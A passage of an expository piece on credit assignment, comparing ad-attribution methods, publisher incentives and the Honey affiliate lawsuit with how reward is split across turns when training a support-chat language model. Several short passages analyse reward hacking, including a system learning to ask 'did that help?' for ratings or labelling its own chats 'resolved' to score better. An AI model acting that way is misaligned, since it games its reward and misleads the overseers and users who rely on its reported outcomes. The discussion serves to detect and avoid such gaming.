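The same three researchers have since proposed a compromise in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023). The platform runs experiments on some campaigns and trains a model to predict their results from simple campaign-level data, such as the campaign's settings, conversion rate and last-click conversions. It then applies the model to campaigns without an experiment.

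In a test on 2,226 experimental results from Meta, Facebook's parent company, the model explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar among campaigns that weren't used to fit it. Last-click conversions, used directly as the estimate, explained 19%. Yet they were also one of the model's most useful inputs, and adding them to a simpler version raised the figure from 46% to 85%. Last-click counts were a third too high on average, and twice the true effect in travel. But campaigns with more last-click conversions usually had larger effects, which is why a biased measure like this can be very useful once experiments have measured its bias.

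This takes many experiments on campaigns similar to those being predicted. With 50 experiments the model explained 37% of the variation, and for advertisers missing from the training data it explained 72%. It did much worse on small advertisers when trained only on larger ones. Gordon and colleagues also warn against assuming that last click would be as informative for search ads, where intent drives the clicks. Decisions improved less than one might expect from the jump from 19% to 88%. The model's result on whether a campaign had cleared a set threshold differed from the experiment's in 8–12% of cases, compared with 12–20% for last click.

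Amazon uses experiments to set the credit for individual touchpoints. Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, say that experiments alone are too noisy and too coarse for this, since they measure whole campaigns. Amazon therefore finds the mix of attribution models that best predicts its experimental results, then applies the same mix to each touchpoint. In their example, last touch has a weight of 0.6 and a machine-learned model has a weight of 0.4. If a customer sees a brand ad and then a product ad, last touch gives the ads 0 and 1, and the learned model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The brand ad gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the credit and the product ad gets 0.88.

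This ties the campaign totals to real effects, but it doesn't test how a rule divides credit within a customer's journey. Two rules that give every campaign the same total would fit the experiments equally well, even if they divided the credit differently for every customer.

### The closing question again

In the support conversation, "did that help?" is like a search ad. The system asks it after the connection has come back, so satisfied customers reach the question regardless of its wording.

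Suppose that 600 of 1,000 customers reach the closing question and give an average of 4.7 stars, while the other 400 average 1.95, for an overall average of 3.6 as in the earlier example. A simple comparison credits the question with 2.75 stars. If the question has no effect on ratings, the entire difference is due to selection. Customers who leave without giving a rating would distort the comparison further.

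More data from the transcripts would help somewhat. Among conversations where the customer says the connection is back, a trainer could compare those with the question to those without it. But customers in a hurry may leave before the question and also rate the conversation differently, and the transcript may not show that they were in a hurry.

Training on fresh conversations and giving each message the full result as credit still avoids this bias on average. The danger is greater when a trainer fits a reward model to old transcripts. A reward model is a learned function that scores messages in place of the real outcome, and it could easily learn to associate "did that help?" with five-star ratings and reward the system for asking it.

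A holdout test would show whether the question affects ratings. When the system is about to ask the question, it randomly either asks it or sends a plain goodbye. The provider then compares ratings for everyone randomized, including customers who never answered the question. The last turn is the easiest to test this way because almost nothing comes after it, whereas testing an earlier turn means running the rest of the conversation again. A last-turn test also needs far fewer people than an ad test. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, about 1,600 rated conversations in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a star.

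The provider should also look at different groups of customers separately, as eBay did. The question may do nothing for most of the people who see it, whose connection is clearly working, but it may still matter a great deal to the few who would otherwise have left with the problem half fixed.

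## Shapley values and removal effects

Experiments on every ad are rarely practical, so many advertisers rely on data-driven attribution, which estimates each ad's contribution from records of past journeys. In Google's *Data-driven attribution methodology*, a statistical model first uses journeys that ended in a purchase and journeys that didn't to estimate how likely a customer is to convert after a given sequence of touchpoints. An algorithm then turns these probabilities into shares of credit. Most published methods do this by rerunning the model without some of a journey's touchpoints and measuring how far the probability falls.

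### Two ads and four conversion rates

Suppose a shop runs two ads, A and B, and anyone who sees both sees A first. The fitted model gives these conversion rates:

| Ads seen | Conversion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A only | 30% |
| B only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

Of every 100 customers who see both ad A and ad B, 60 buy. Ten would have bought anyway, so the ads account for 50 purchases. A alone would add 20 purchases, and B alone would add 10. The remaining 20 happen only when a customer sees both ads, and the methods differ mainly in how they divide those 20.

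The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides joint earnings among partners. The analyst adds the ads one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each ad raises the rate. Adding A first raises the rate from 10% to 30%, which is 20 points. Adding it second raises the rate from 20% to 60%, which is 40 points, so A's average is 30. B adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its average is 20. The two averages sum to the 50 points that the ads produced together.

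With n ads, the share of ad i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other ads, |S| is the number of ads in S, and v(S) is the conversion rate for a customer who sees only those ads. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the ads in S come before i. The formula is attractive mainly because it is the only rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole, two ads that always add the same amount must get the same share, and an ad that never adds anything must get zero.

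The removal effect is a simpler measure: the fall in the conversion rate when one ad is removed and the other stays. Without A the rate falls from 60% to 20%, so A's removal effect is 40 percentage points. Without B it falls to 30%, so B's is 30. These add up to 70 because both include the 20 joint purchases in full. To get shares that add up to 50, the analyst multiplies both by 50/70, which gives 28.6 and 21.4. The scaled figures no longer measure what the shop would lose by dropping an ad.

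A third method, from a team at Google, removes the ads from the end backwards. Shender, Nasiri Amini and colleagues (2020), in *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution*, call it backwards elimination. Dropping B takes the rate from 60% to 30%, so B gets 30. Dropping A as well takes it from 30% to 10%, so A gets 20. All the joint purchases go to the later ad, and the ranking of the two ads flips:

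| Method | A | B | No ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Removal effects, rescaled | 28.6 | 21.4 | 10 |
| Backwards elimination | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Last click | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Shender and colleagues prefer their method for bidding, because an advertiser deciding what to pay for A doesn't know whether the customer will ever see B. They consider the Shapley value a reasonable choice for comparing campaigns afterwards.

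The last column matters at least as much. Ten of the 60 purchases should not be credited to any ad, yet last click credits all 60 to B. In one of Shender and colleagues' simulations, an ad doubles a customer's purchase rate for a day, raises it by half on the second day and by a fifth after that. Every customer sees the ad once, at a random time in a 30-day window. Even this very effective ad earns only about 12% of the credit for the month's purchases, because the other 88% would have happened without it.

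### Removing a channel from a Markov chain

Analysts often compute removal effects with a Markov chain, a model of a journey in which the next step depends only on the current one (or the last few). They use past journeys to estimate how often customers at each channel move to each other channel, buy, or leave for good.

Suppose half the customers start at channel A and half at B. From A, 20% buy, 40% go on to B and 40% leave. From B, half buy and half leave. The overall conversion rate is then

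0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 45%

To remove B, the analyst sends everyone who would have gone to B to the exit instead. Only customers who go straight from A to a purchase still buy, so the rate drops from 45% to 10%, and B's removal effect is 35 points. Removing A leaves 25%, for an effect of 20. Rescaled to the 45 points available, B gets 28.6 and A gets 16.4. This chain contains no way to buy without seeing an ad, so none of the 45 points are set aside for customers who would have bought without one.

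Sending people to the exit when a channel is removed is a strong assumption. When eBay stopped running ads on its own name, nearly all the people who had been clicking them took the free link instead. A Markov chain built this way would have counted them all as lost customers.

### Where the conversion rates come from

The Shapley shares reflect the ads' causal effects only if the fitted model does, and the arithmetic can't test that. Suppose the people who saw both ads were mostly keen shoppers who would have bought 60% of the time anyway, and something similar explains the other rates. The records would look the same, and the Shapley value would still give 30 purchases to A and 20 to B, although neither ad had any effect.

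An early data-driven method came from Shao and Li (2011), in *Data-driven multi-touch attribution models*. Alongside a regression, they proposed a simple formula based on conversion rates. With two ads it is

credit for A = P(buy | A) + ½ × [ P(buy | A and B) − P(buy | A) − P(buy | B) ]

With the rates above, A gets 30 + 5 = 35 and B gets 20 + 5 = 25. The total is 60 because the formula also splits the ten purchases that needed no ad equally between them. ClickZ's *The Math Behind Multi-Touch Attribution*, a column by the paper's presenter, warns that the factor that best predicts an outcome may not be the one that contributes most to it. For example, butter might predict weight gain better than pancakes do, even if the pancakes add more of the weight.

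A year later, Dalessandro, Stitelman and colleagues (2012), in *Causally Motivated Attribution for Online Advertising*, showed that this formula gives the same percentages as the Shapley value if no ad after the second has any effect. They also listed what has to be true before anyone can read the credits as effects:

- The ad comes before the purchase.
- The data include everything that influences both who sees the ad and who buys.
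- Every kind of customer had some chance of seeing the ad and some chance of not seeing it.

They think the second and third conditions very probably fail in campaigns with many channels, because each firm uses its own private data to pick likely buyers. In that case, they would call the results "channel importance" and drop the causal claim.

Dalessandro and colleagues also measured how serious the problem is in four campaigns run by their own firm. They treated a customer's earlier visits to the advertiser's site, or earlier purchases there, as another channel. This channel received between 38% and 73% of the credit for conversions, which would otherwise have been divided among the ads.

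The argument for the Shapley value was about incentives. Suppose two channels achieve nothing separately but a lot together, and one always comes last. A rule based on the actual order gives the last channel all the credit, so the first one quits, and the last one becomes useless too. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over all orders. In a simulation with 50 million customers, one channel showed huge numbers of nearly useless ads. Last touch credited it with 4,406 conversions, while the Shapley value credited it with 409. But the simulated customers bought only because of ads, so the simulation tested how the method handles position bias, not how it handles selection.

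### How a Shapley value can become an equal split

Shapley values depend heavily on what v(S) measures. Zhao, Mahboobi and Bagheri (2018), in *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising*, define it as the revenue from buyers who had contact with no channel outside S. With 20 channels there are 1,048,576 such sets, but they prove that splitting each buyer's revenue equally among the different channels the buyer encountered gives the same Shapley values. On a real campaign with 18 channels, this reduced the computation time from 17 hours to about two minutes.

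The shortcut is the same as the linear rule, except that it counts repeat contacts once. An analyst could therefore replace the linear rule with this method from game theory and get almost the same report. If a banner was shown to every buyer but nobody noticed it, the banner still gets a full share of every sale. The fairness conditions still hold because, under this definition, a channel contributes to a sale just by reaching the buyer.

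*Shapley Meets Uniform* takes its title from this equal split, which is also called "uniform". The paper shows how common rules can fail and proposes a counterfactual adjusted Shapley value, which corrects the ordinary one for what would have happened without the ad. It models customers as moving through stages on the way to a purchase, with an ad having different effects at different stages. Under that model, the new measure is an adjusted equal split in which repeats count once. The adjustment distinguishes a useful ad from one that was merely present, and it has to be calculated from the estimated effects.

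More recent work tries to remove selection from the estimates. *CausalMTA* (Yao, Gong and colleagues, 2022) first gives less weight to journeys that are typical of one kind of customer. If 10% of all customers see a certain sequence of ads but 40% of students do, a student's journey with that sequence gets a weight of 0.10/0.40, or a quarter. It then trains the prediction model so that the model's internal summary of the journey so far carries as little information as possible about which channel comes next. This is meant to separate recent behaviour, such as which ads the customer has already viewed, from the choice of ad.

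On data from two phone shops on Alibaba's platform, search ads lost credit after the correction, which fits what happened at eBay. On a public dataset, the model also predicted conversions better than competing models. This is limited evidence that it assigns credit correctly, because a model can predict purchases well by recognising keen customers, whatever effect the ads have. Yao and colleagues also assume that fixed traits, such as age, and changing behaviour bias the data independently. Their last step sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest to total 100%, so the ads again get credit for purchases that would have happened without them.

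A holdout test can supply data missing from the records. If the platform logs when each withheld ad would have appeared, the model that Shender and colleagues describe can estimate the ad's effect separately from the interest that led to the search.

### Sharing a reward over the words of an answer

*SCAR* (Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards; Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley values to training language models. Normally a reward model gives a finished answer one score. SCAR divides that score among the answer's words, phrases or sentences. To value a set of pieces, it replaces all the others with blanks and runs the reward model on what remains. An exact calculation for N pieces would take 2^N scores, but treating neighbouring pieces as blocks reduces this to roughly N².

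In one example, the model completes a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while the complaint gets negative credit overall. An older method, which divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, gives much of the credit to the final full stop.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with the usual single reward at the end and with an equal split over all words. These are the average reward scores of the trained models:

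| Task | Reward at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The equal split did much worse than SCAR, so the gain can't come only from rewarding the model earlier. A separate AI judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training 61% of the time, and SCAR's replies to instructions 56% of the time.

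Cao and colleagues also prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, because the shares add up to the original score. But this guarantee applies to the total reward, and their training method, like many others, credits each choice only with the rewards that come from that point on. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless because a later choice can't change them. In SCAR, a later choice can change an earlier reward, because the Shapley share of an early piece depends on what follows it.

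Suppose the system in the support conversation has asked about the router light and can now suggest one of two fixes. A fix based on the customer's answer always works, but would be useless without the question. A general fix works 60% of the time, whether or not the question was asked. The first fix is better, but its Shapley share is only 0.5, because the question gets the other half. The general fix gets 0.6. Training that uses only each fix's own share would therefore teach the system to suggest the worse one.

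### Deleting a turn

Filling the gaps with blanks is a shortcut even within a single answer. Cao and colleagues write that the policy would ideally generate new text for the missing parts, and they acknowledge that their version needs a reward model that can score incomplete text. The shortcut is much worse in a conversation, because another person has replied to the missing part.

If the question about the light is removed, for instance, the customer answers "orange" to a greeting. A reward model will still score this transcript, but it is hard to say what the score means. If the score depends mostly on the ending, where the customer is satisfied, removing the question barely changes it, so the question gets almost no credit. If the model penalises incoherence, the question gets credit for preventing a gap in the transcript, but so would any pointless question that the customer happened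 to answer.

People who use Shapley values to explain machine learning models have argued about a similar problem. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) cites critics who object that the calculation gives weight to combinations of data that may be impossible. It also cites the reply that an analyst may set the inputs to anything if the aim is to explain how a model responds to them. That is a fair defence when explaining a reward model, but it doesn't help a trainer who wants to know what the customer would have done.

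Advertising has a milder form of the same problem. A banner may lead someone to search for a product and click a search ad, so removing the banner should often remove the click as well. *A Graphical Point Process Framework for Understanding Removal Effects in Multi-Touch Attribution* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines two removal effects. The direct effect keeps all later touchpoints. The total effect also removes later actions by the customer, with a probability that depends on how much the removed ad encouraged them. If a banner makes a search four times as likely at that moment, removing the banner also removes the search three times out of four. The total effect keeps emails and other ads that the firm sends on its own schedule.

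This works because deleting a search leaves a journey that some customer might really have had. But a conversation with a message missing needs a new continuation. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates these continuations with language models that role-play social situations such as negotiations. For each set of messages, it keeps those messages and the partner's replies to them, deletes the rest, and has two models continue the conversation. It does this for up to 200 sets per dialogue, with two continuations per set, then trains a reward model on the resulting Shapley values.

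In the paper's worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game before helping Benjamin with a speech. Her four messages state what she wants, make an offer, improve the offer and close the deal. The messages' Shapley values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, so the closing message gets the least credit, whereas last-click attribution would give it all the credit. On 14 difficult scenarios, a model trained with Shapley credit scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals, as judged by GPT-4o. Using the continuations without the Shapley calculation gave 6.89, and an earlier method in which a language model assigns the credit directly gave 6.68. With a different and stronger conversation partner, the lead over the earlier method shrank to 0.1 points.

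Two problems remain. The history before the new continuation can still be missing messages. Mia's second message, for example, begins "In return", which makes little sense without the first. Feng and colleagues also rescale the values within each dialogue so that the best message gets 10 and the worst gets 0. The best message in a disastrous negotiation therefore scores the same as the best message in a successful one.

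*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes Shapley-style shares without any reruns. It traces which statements in a single record build on which others, and calculates the shares from those links. This could show that the reset relied on the word "orange", but it seems less suited to showing whether the system would have suggested a reset anyway.

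Another solution is to use fewer subsets. Five messages have 32 subsets, but the support conversation passed through only six of them: no messages, the greeting alone, the greeting and the question, and so on to the end. Backwards elimination needs only these six, and none of them skips a message. A trainer can also have the policy continue the conversation from each of these points, so that the question about the light gets credit for making the right suggestion more likely. Ad A got no such credit under backwards elimination, because the method ignores any ads that might have followed.

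## What publishers and affiliates did when paid by the last touch

The methods above take the record of who saw which ads as given, but the firms paid according to the credit can often change that record. A publisher (a website or app that sells ad space) can choose which people see an ad. An advertising platform can report a click later than it happened. An affiliate, who earns a commission for sending customers to a shop, can try to make its link the last one before the purchase. All three can produce late-stage inflation, where firms place or exaggerate their contribution close to the purchase because the credit goes there.

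Some economists and computer scientists therefore treat a credit rule as a payment scheme and ask how firms will respond to it. They disagree about how bad last touch is, mainly because they make different assumptions about what publishers know and can do.

### Too many ads, even from honest publishers

Last touch can waste money even if no publisher tries to exploit it. *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) models an advertiser that buys ads on two sites and competes with a different local rival on each. The higher bidder wins the ad slot and pays the other's bid. The sites know no more about customers than the advertiser does, and they don't choose who sees the ad. After the campaign, the advertiser splits credit for the revenue between the sites. It then sets its bid at each site to maximize the revenue credited to that site minus the cost of the ads there.

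Berman mostly assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a second ad adds less than the first. In an extreme case with invented numbers, the second ad does nothing. A sale is worth $5, and one customer in ten buys immediately after seeing the first ad, so that ad is worth 50 cents. Every customer visits site 1 and then site 2, and the rival's bid at each site is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1.

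An ad on one site is useless if the customer also sees the ad on the other, so the advertiser should bid less than 50 cents. If it bids *b* cents on both sites, it wins *b*% of the auctions, and an ad is worth 50 − 50 × *b*/100 cents on average. The best bid equals that value, so it is about 33 cents.

Under last touch, anyone who buys after the first ad does so before reaching site 2, so site 1 gets full credit and the advertiser bids the full 50 cents there. It wins half of those auctions. All of the overlap then counts against site 2, where the bid falls to 50 − 50 × 0.5 = 25 cents. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, which leads to a bid of 40 cents on both sites. For every 100 customers, the results are:

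| Rule | Bids (cents) | Ads bought | Value of sales | Cost of ads | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 33 and 33 | 67 | $27.78 | $11.11 | $16.67 |
| Shapley value | 40 and 40 | 80 | $32.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Last touch | 50 and 25 | 75 | $31.25 | $15.63 | $15.63 |

Both rules lead the advertiser to buy too many ads. The advertiser buys even more under the Shapley value here, but still earns more than under last touch because it overpays less on site 1.

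Last touch favours the earlier site only because customers can buy right after the first ad. If they all waited until they had visited both sites, the earlier site would get no credit for anyone who saw the ad twice.

Berman also considers an advertiser that does no attribution and bids the same amount on both sites. With diminishing returns, last touch is never the most profitable of the three options. The Shapley value is the most profitable when one of the sites gets few visits. When the sites are as similar as in the example, the single bid is the most profitable, and in the example it is exactly the optimal bid. Even in the worst case, each option earns at least 87.5% of the best possible profit. The choice of rule mostly moves money between the advertiser and the publishers.

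In general, no rule for splitting the revenue achieves the highest possible profit. Berman traces this to the economist Bengt Holmström's result that if team members' shares must add up to what the team earns, some members will have the wrong incentives. In the example, when a customer sees both ads, each ad has an incremental effect of zero, but the rule still has to credit somebody for the sale.

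### Publishers who pick the buyers

*Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives the publishers more power. They can use information about their users that the advertiser doesn't have to decide who sees the ad.

Huang's opening example has two equally common kinds of user. User A always buys, with or without the ad. User B never buys without it and buys half the time after seeing it. The publisher can tell them apart, but the advertiser can't. The publisher is also the last to show the ad, so under last touch it gets the credit for every purchase by someone who saw the ad there. The advertiser is willing to pay $4 per conversion, so its next bid is $4 times the credited conversion rate:

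| Who sees the ad | Credited conversion rate | Next bid | Share who buy because of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 100% | $4 | 0% |
| A and B | 75% | $3 | 25% |
| B only | 50% | $2 | 50% |

The bids are in exactly the wrong order, because the publisher gets the highest bid by showing the ad only to people who don't need it. eBay's search ads reached many such people simply because they were already searching, but this publisher has a reason to look for them.

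The publisher in this example gets paid for each ad it shows, not for each sale. But today's credit affects tomorrow's bids, so in practice it earns something for the sale too. Huang proves that, once bids have settled down, standard rules such as last touch give a publisher the same incentives as this one-off payment for each ad:

payment = (1 − η) × b + η × (b / r) × credit

Here b is the usual bid, r is the credited conversion rate, and credit is the publisher's share of the conversion (zero if there wasn't one). The weight η is larger if the publisher cares more about future income or bids respond more strongly to credit. For example, with a bid of $2, a rate of 50% and η = ½, the publisher effectively gets $1 for showing the ad and another $2 if it receives full credit for a conversion.

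Huang then looks for the payment rule that earns the advertiser the most. A publisher that shows the ad gives up the chance to show another, and only that publisher knows what this costs. Suppose a user who costs one publisher a lot tends to cost the others a lot too. If two publishers both show a user the ad, the cost was probably low for both, so the advertiser didn't need to offer much. Under certain conditions, the best rule then pays a publisher only when the user converts and no other publisher showed the ad. If costs moved in opposite directions instead, it could be best to pay only when every publisher had shown it.

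To see which case applies, Huang ran a week-long experiment in 2023 with an unnamed online service. It placed random bids for 117,905 people who visited both of two large publishers, and it counted a visit to the advertiser's site as a conversion because purchases were too rare. The publishers' costs did tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.24 on a logarithmic scale. Huang then simulated how the publishers would respond to each rule if the advertiser had a fixed budget:

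| Rule | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| Pay only a publisher that showed the ad alone | 146.6% |
| First touch | 122.6% |
| Last touch | 121.1% |
| Linear | 110.3% |
| Shapley value | 110.2% |
| Fixed price per ad | 109.4% |
| Fixed price per conversion | 105.2% |

The best rule raises the return by about 20% over first touch and by almost 40% over a fixed price per conversion. First and last touch do better than the Shapley value because they pay only one publisher when both show the ad, which is closer to paying neither.

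The best rule for paying publishers is a terrible measure of what they contributed. People who saw both ads visited the advertiser's site two to three times as often as people who saw one, but the rule pays nothing for those visits.

The experiment also provides little evidence about user A. None of the 5,740 people who saw no ad visited the site, so there were few or no people who were certain to visit for a publisher to target. The estimated gain comes mainly from paying less for users who were cheap anyway. The ranking could be different for a company with many regular customers, like eBay.

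### Why the two rankings differ

Berman ranks the Shapley value above last touch, at least when one site gets few visits, and Huang ranks it below. The two results are compatible because the models describe different situations. In Berman's main case, a second ad adds less than the first, and the publishers sell slots to the highest bidder. Credit matters only because it changes the advertiser's bids, and the Shapley value helps by making both bids reflect the overlap. In Huang's data, the ads reinforce each other, and the publishers choose whom to show them to. The Shapley value is then at a disadvantage because it pays everyone involved, so the advertiser pays two publishers for a user whom both would have reached cheaply.

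Huang's assumption about publishers seems closer to how large platforms work, because these platforms know far more about their users than an advertiser does. But the exact percentages come from one advertiser, two publishers and a simulation of how the publishers would react. Huang didn't observe any publisher changing its behaviour after a rule change. Berman's results are purely theoretical.

### Reporting clicks late

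Both models also depend on an accurate record of ads and clicks. This was easier to ensure when clicks often passed through a separate measurement company, which noted the time. Newer systems send the customer straight to the shop or app store and let the platform report the click separately, so the advertiser has to trust the time the platform reports.

An, Qi and colleagues (2025) work out in *Beyond Last-Click* what platforms gain by abusing that trust. Suppose a customer clicks an ad on one platform at 10:40, clicks another on a second platform at 10:50 and buys at 11:00. If the first platform waits 15 minutes before reporting, its click appears to come at 10:55 and gets the credit. If it waits 25 minutes, the report arrives after the purchase and the platform gets no credit. Platforms have to choose a delay without knowing when the customer will buy.

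Take two identical platforms that use the same delay, and let *q* be the chance that a report still arrives in time. One of them gets the credit unless both are late, so each can expect

½ × [1 − (1 − q)²] = q − q²/2

A platform that reported immediately would never be late, so it would get the credit at least whenever the other platform was late, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Both platforms will keep delaying only if neither would gain by switching to honest reporting. That requires *q* − *q*²/2 ≥ 1 − *q*, so *q* must be at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

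Equal delays don't change the order of the clicks, so last-click attribution identifies the true last click when both reports arrive in time. This happens with probability *q*², which can be as low as 34%, below the 50% accuracy of a coin toss. In that case, the wrong platform gets the credit 49% of the time, and neither platform gets it the other 17%. If the platforms differ, the accuracy of last-click attribution can fall almost to zero.

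An and colleagues propose a rule called the Peer-Validated Mechanism, in which a platform's credit depends on what the *other* platforms report. Its own report only has to arrive before the purchase. With two identical platforms, each gets credit if the other's click came earlier than the median click. There are three possibilities:

- One click is earlier than the median and the other later (50%). The later one gets the credit, which is correct.
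- Both are earlier (25%). Both get credit, including the true last click.
- Both are later (25%). Neither gets credit.

The true last click therefore gets credit 75% of the time. A platform can't earn more by delaying its report. An and colleagues prove that, for identical platforms, no other rule that always makes honest reporting the best choice is more accurate.

The drawback is that the advertiser sometimes pays twice for one sale and sometimes pays nothing, so the credit adds up to one per sale only on average. The advertiser also has to know how click times are usually distributed. Platforms might try to distort the advertiser's estimate of that distribution instead, a problem An and colleagues leave for later work.

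The gap between 34% and 75% is also much larger than an advertiser should expect with two platforms. In simulations based on real click times from four platforms, the new rule improved accuracy by only 4 percentage points with two identical platforms and by 30 points with five. An and colleagues show that platforms can gain by delaying, but they don't measure how often platforms do it. They also aim only to find the true last click, which may not have caused the sale.

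### The Honey lawsuit

Honey is a free browser extension that looks for coupons when a shopper reaches the checkout. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion, and in December 2024 a group of online creators sued PayPal over commissions they say they lost.

The *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains how these creators earn money. A YouTuber recommends a laptop and links to the shop. When a viewer clicks the link, the browser stores a code that identifies the YouTuber. If the viewer buys, the shop pays a commission of up to 40% of the price to whoever's code was stored last.

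The creators allege that Honey replaced their codes with its own. According to the complaint, when a shopper interacted with Honey's pop-up, the extension opened a hidden tab for a couple of seconds and overwrote the stored code. They say that, until at least December 2024, this happened even when Honey found no coupon and the shopper just closed the pop-up.

Many affiliate networks, the companies that connect shops with affiliates, have "stand-down" rules against this, which require an extension to leave the sale alone if another affiliate's code is already there. The creators allege that Honey obeyed these rules only when it suspected that the person browsing was a tester or auditor. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, lists the signs Honey allegedly used, including the age of the account, the number of cashback points and whether the browser had visited an affiliate network's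 own website.

PayPal disputes the claims. Net Influencer's *PayPal Honey Extension Lawsuit Dismissed, Influencers Get Chance to Amend Claims* quotes the company as saying that "Honey follows industry rules and practices, including last-click attribution."

That defence worked at first. On 21 November 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case but allowed the creators to try again. She agreed with PayPal that the creators' loss came from the last-click system, which PayPal doesn't control. The creators also hadn't shown in their complaint that their contracts entitled them to the commissions.

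### Sanctions, and a second ruling

The creators filed a new complaint on 5 January 2026. Three affiliate networks then acted against Honey within two weeks, as PPC Land reports:

| Date | Network | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Rakuten Advertising | Removed Honey from the network, cutting it off from about 2,000 shops |
| 16 January | Impact.com | Found that Honey had broken its policies, suspended its account and removed it from its marketplace |
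| 21 January | Awin Group | Confirmed breaches of its policies and suspended payments |

Impact.com and Awin made their findings under their own policies, not in court. Rakuten declined to comment on its decision. PayPal said that the code responsible predated its purchase of Honey, that it had now switched the code off, and that less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic seemed to be affected. MegaLag, the YouTube investigator who first published the accusations, replies that this percentage means little without a date. The rules were stored on servers, so Honey could at any time change how many shoppers they applied to.

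The harshest penalty had ended by May, when Honey was back on Rakuten's network and using new software that automatically checks when an extension should stand down. PPC Land points out that networks earn money from the affiliates they police, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Freeman allowed all seven of the creators' claims to go ahead. The new complaint quoted contracts that pay the affiliate whose link the customer used last, and described two test purchases by an expert. In the first, the expert clicked one creator's link to the computer maker Dell and bought something without using Honey, and the creator received a commission. When the expert did the same with Honey, the creator's code disappeared and the creator received no commission. Judge Freeman found the claims plausible but did not decide whether they were true.

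PayPal argued that many purchases wouldn't have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. The judge accepted that this might be so, but said it would matter at most for the amount of damages. Her reasoning follows from the contracts, under which the last link earns the commission whether or not it caused the sale. The two test purchases can't show whether Honey causes sales, because the expert was going to buy both times. A holdout test could show this by hiding Honey's pop-up from a random group of shoppers and comparing their purchases with those of shoppers who saw it.

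The dispute is now about what counts as earning a commission. In 2025, Google barred extensions in its Chrome store from claiming commissions without giving the user some benefit. MegaLag says that Honey responded by turning on cashback at nearly all its partner shops, often at 0.1% to 1%. If that is right, Honey could satisfy the rule on a $100 purchase by giving the shopper as little as ten cents.

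As of 29 July 2026, PayPal had not settled the creators' lawsuit, and the court had neither entered judgment against it nor certified the creators as a class (Levine, *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit*, 2025, since updated). The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* (2025, since updated) gives a tentative trial date in late 2027 and reports that Capital One settled a similar lawsuit over its own shopping extension without admitting liability. In a separate case, British users of Honey sued over its discounts. The court hearing the creators' case dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit*, 2026), and the users appealed in July (MediaPost, *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit*, 2026).

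### One policy, no rivals

The advertising problems that depend on rival firms, such as hidden costs and overwritten codes, mostly don't apply to the support conversation, because a single policy generates every turn. Holmström's problem doesn't arise either, since credit in training isn't money and doesn't have to add up to a fixed sum.

Huang's bidding loop carries over to training, with a training update in place of the higher bid. Huang's publishers plan ahead, but training needs no planning to favour whatever the rule rewards. If the rule rewards messages for being close to a good ending, the system may learn to produce the kind of messages that come just before one. This is a particular risk when the reward is the user's final approval.

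A publisher that never gets credit will eventually stop showing the ad. Similarly, a turn that gets no credit in training doesn't improve. If a trainer gave the whole advantage to the last message, the system would practice wording "did that help?" but learn nothing directly about whether to suggest a reset or a new cable.

The main idea of An and colleagues' Peer-Validated Mechanism is that nobody's own report should raise their credit. This is good advice for a support system that marks its own conversations as "resolved," because if the trainer counts that label as success, the system can score better by using it more often. But the mechanism is hard to copy in a conversation. It can check one platform against another because different firms send the reports, whereas the system's turns all come from the same policy and can't provide an independent check on each other. The trainer needs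 evidence from outside the policy, such as whether the router is back online or whether the customer has to contact support again the next day.

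## Splitting one rating across a whole conversation

A rating comes from outside the policy, but it gives no information about single turns. One solution is to learn a score for each turn so that the scores add up to the rating, then train the system on those scores. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried this on small talk in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, using a method called GELI. Their data came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls between pairs of people. The calls lasted 31 minutes on average, and afterwards participants rated how good or bad they had felt, on a scale up to 100. Each rating covers a whole call, which typically has about 159 turns.

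Both speakers in these calls were people, so Lee and colleagues treat one as the system and the other as the user. They learn the scores from what people said, then use the scores to train Meta's language model Llama-2.

### Scores that add up

The general technique is return decomposition. A reward model scores each message in the light of the conversation so far, and the trainer adjusts the model to make this error as small as possible:

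error = average of [ R − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) ]²

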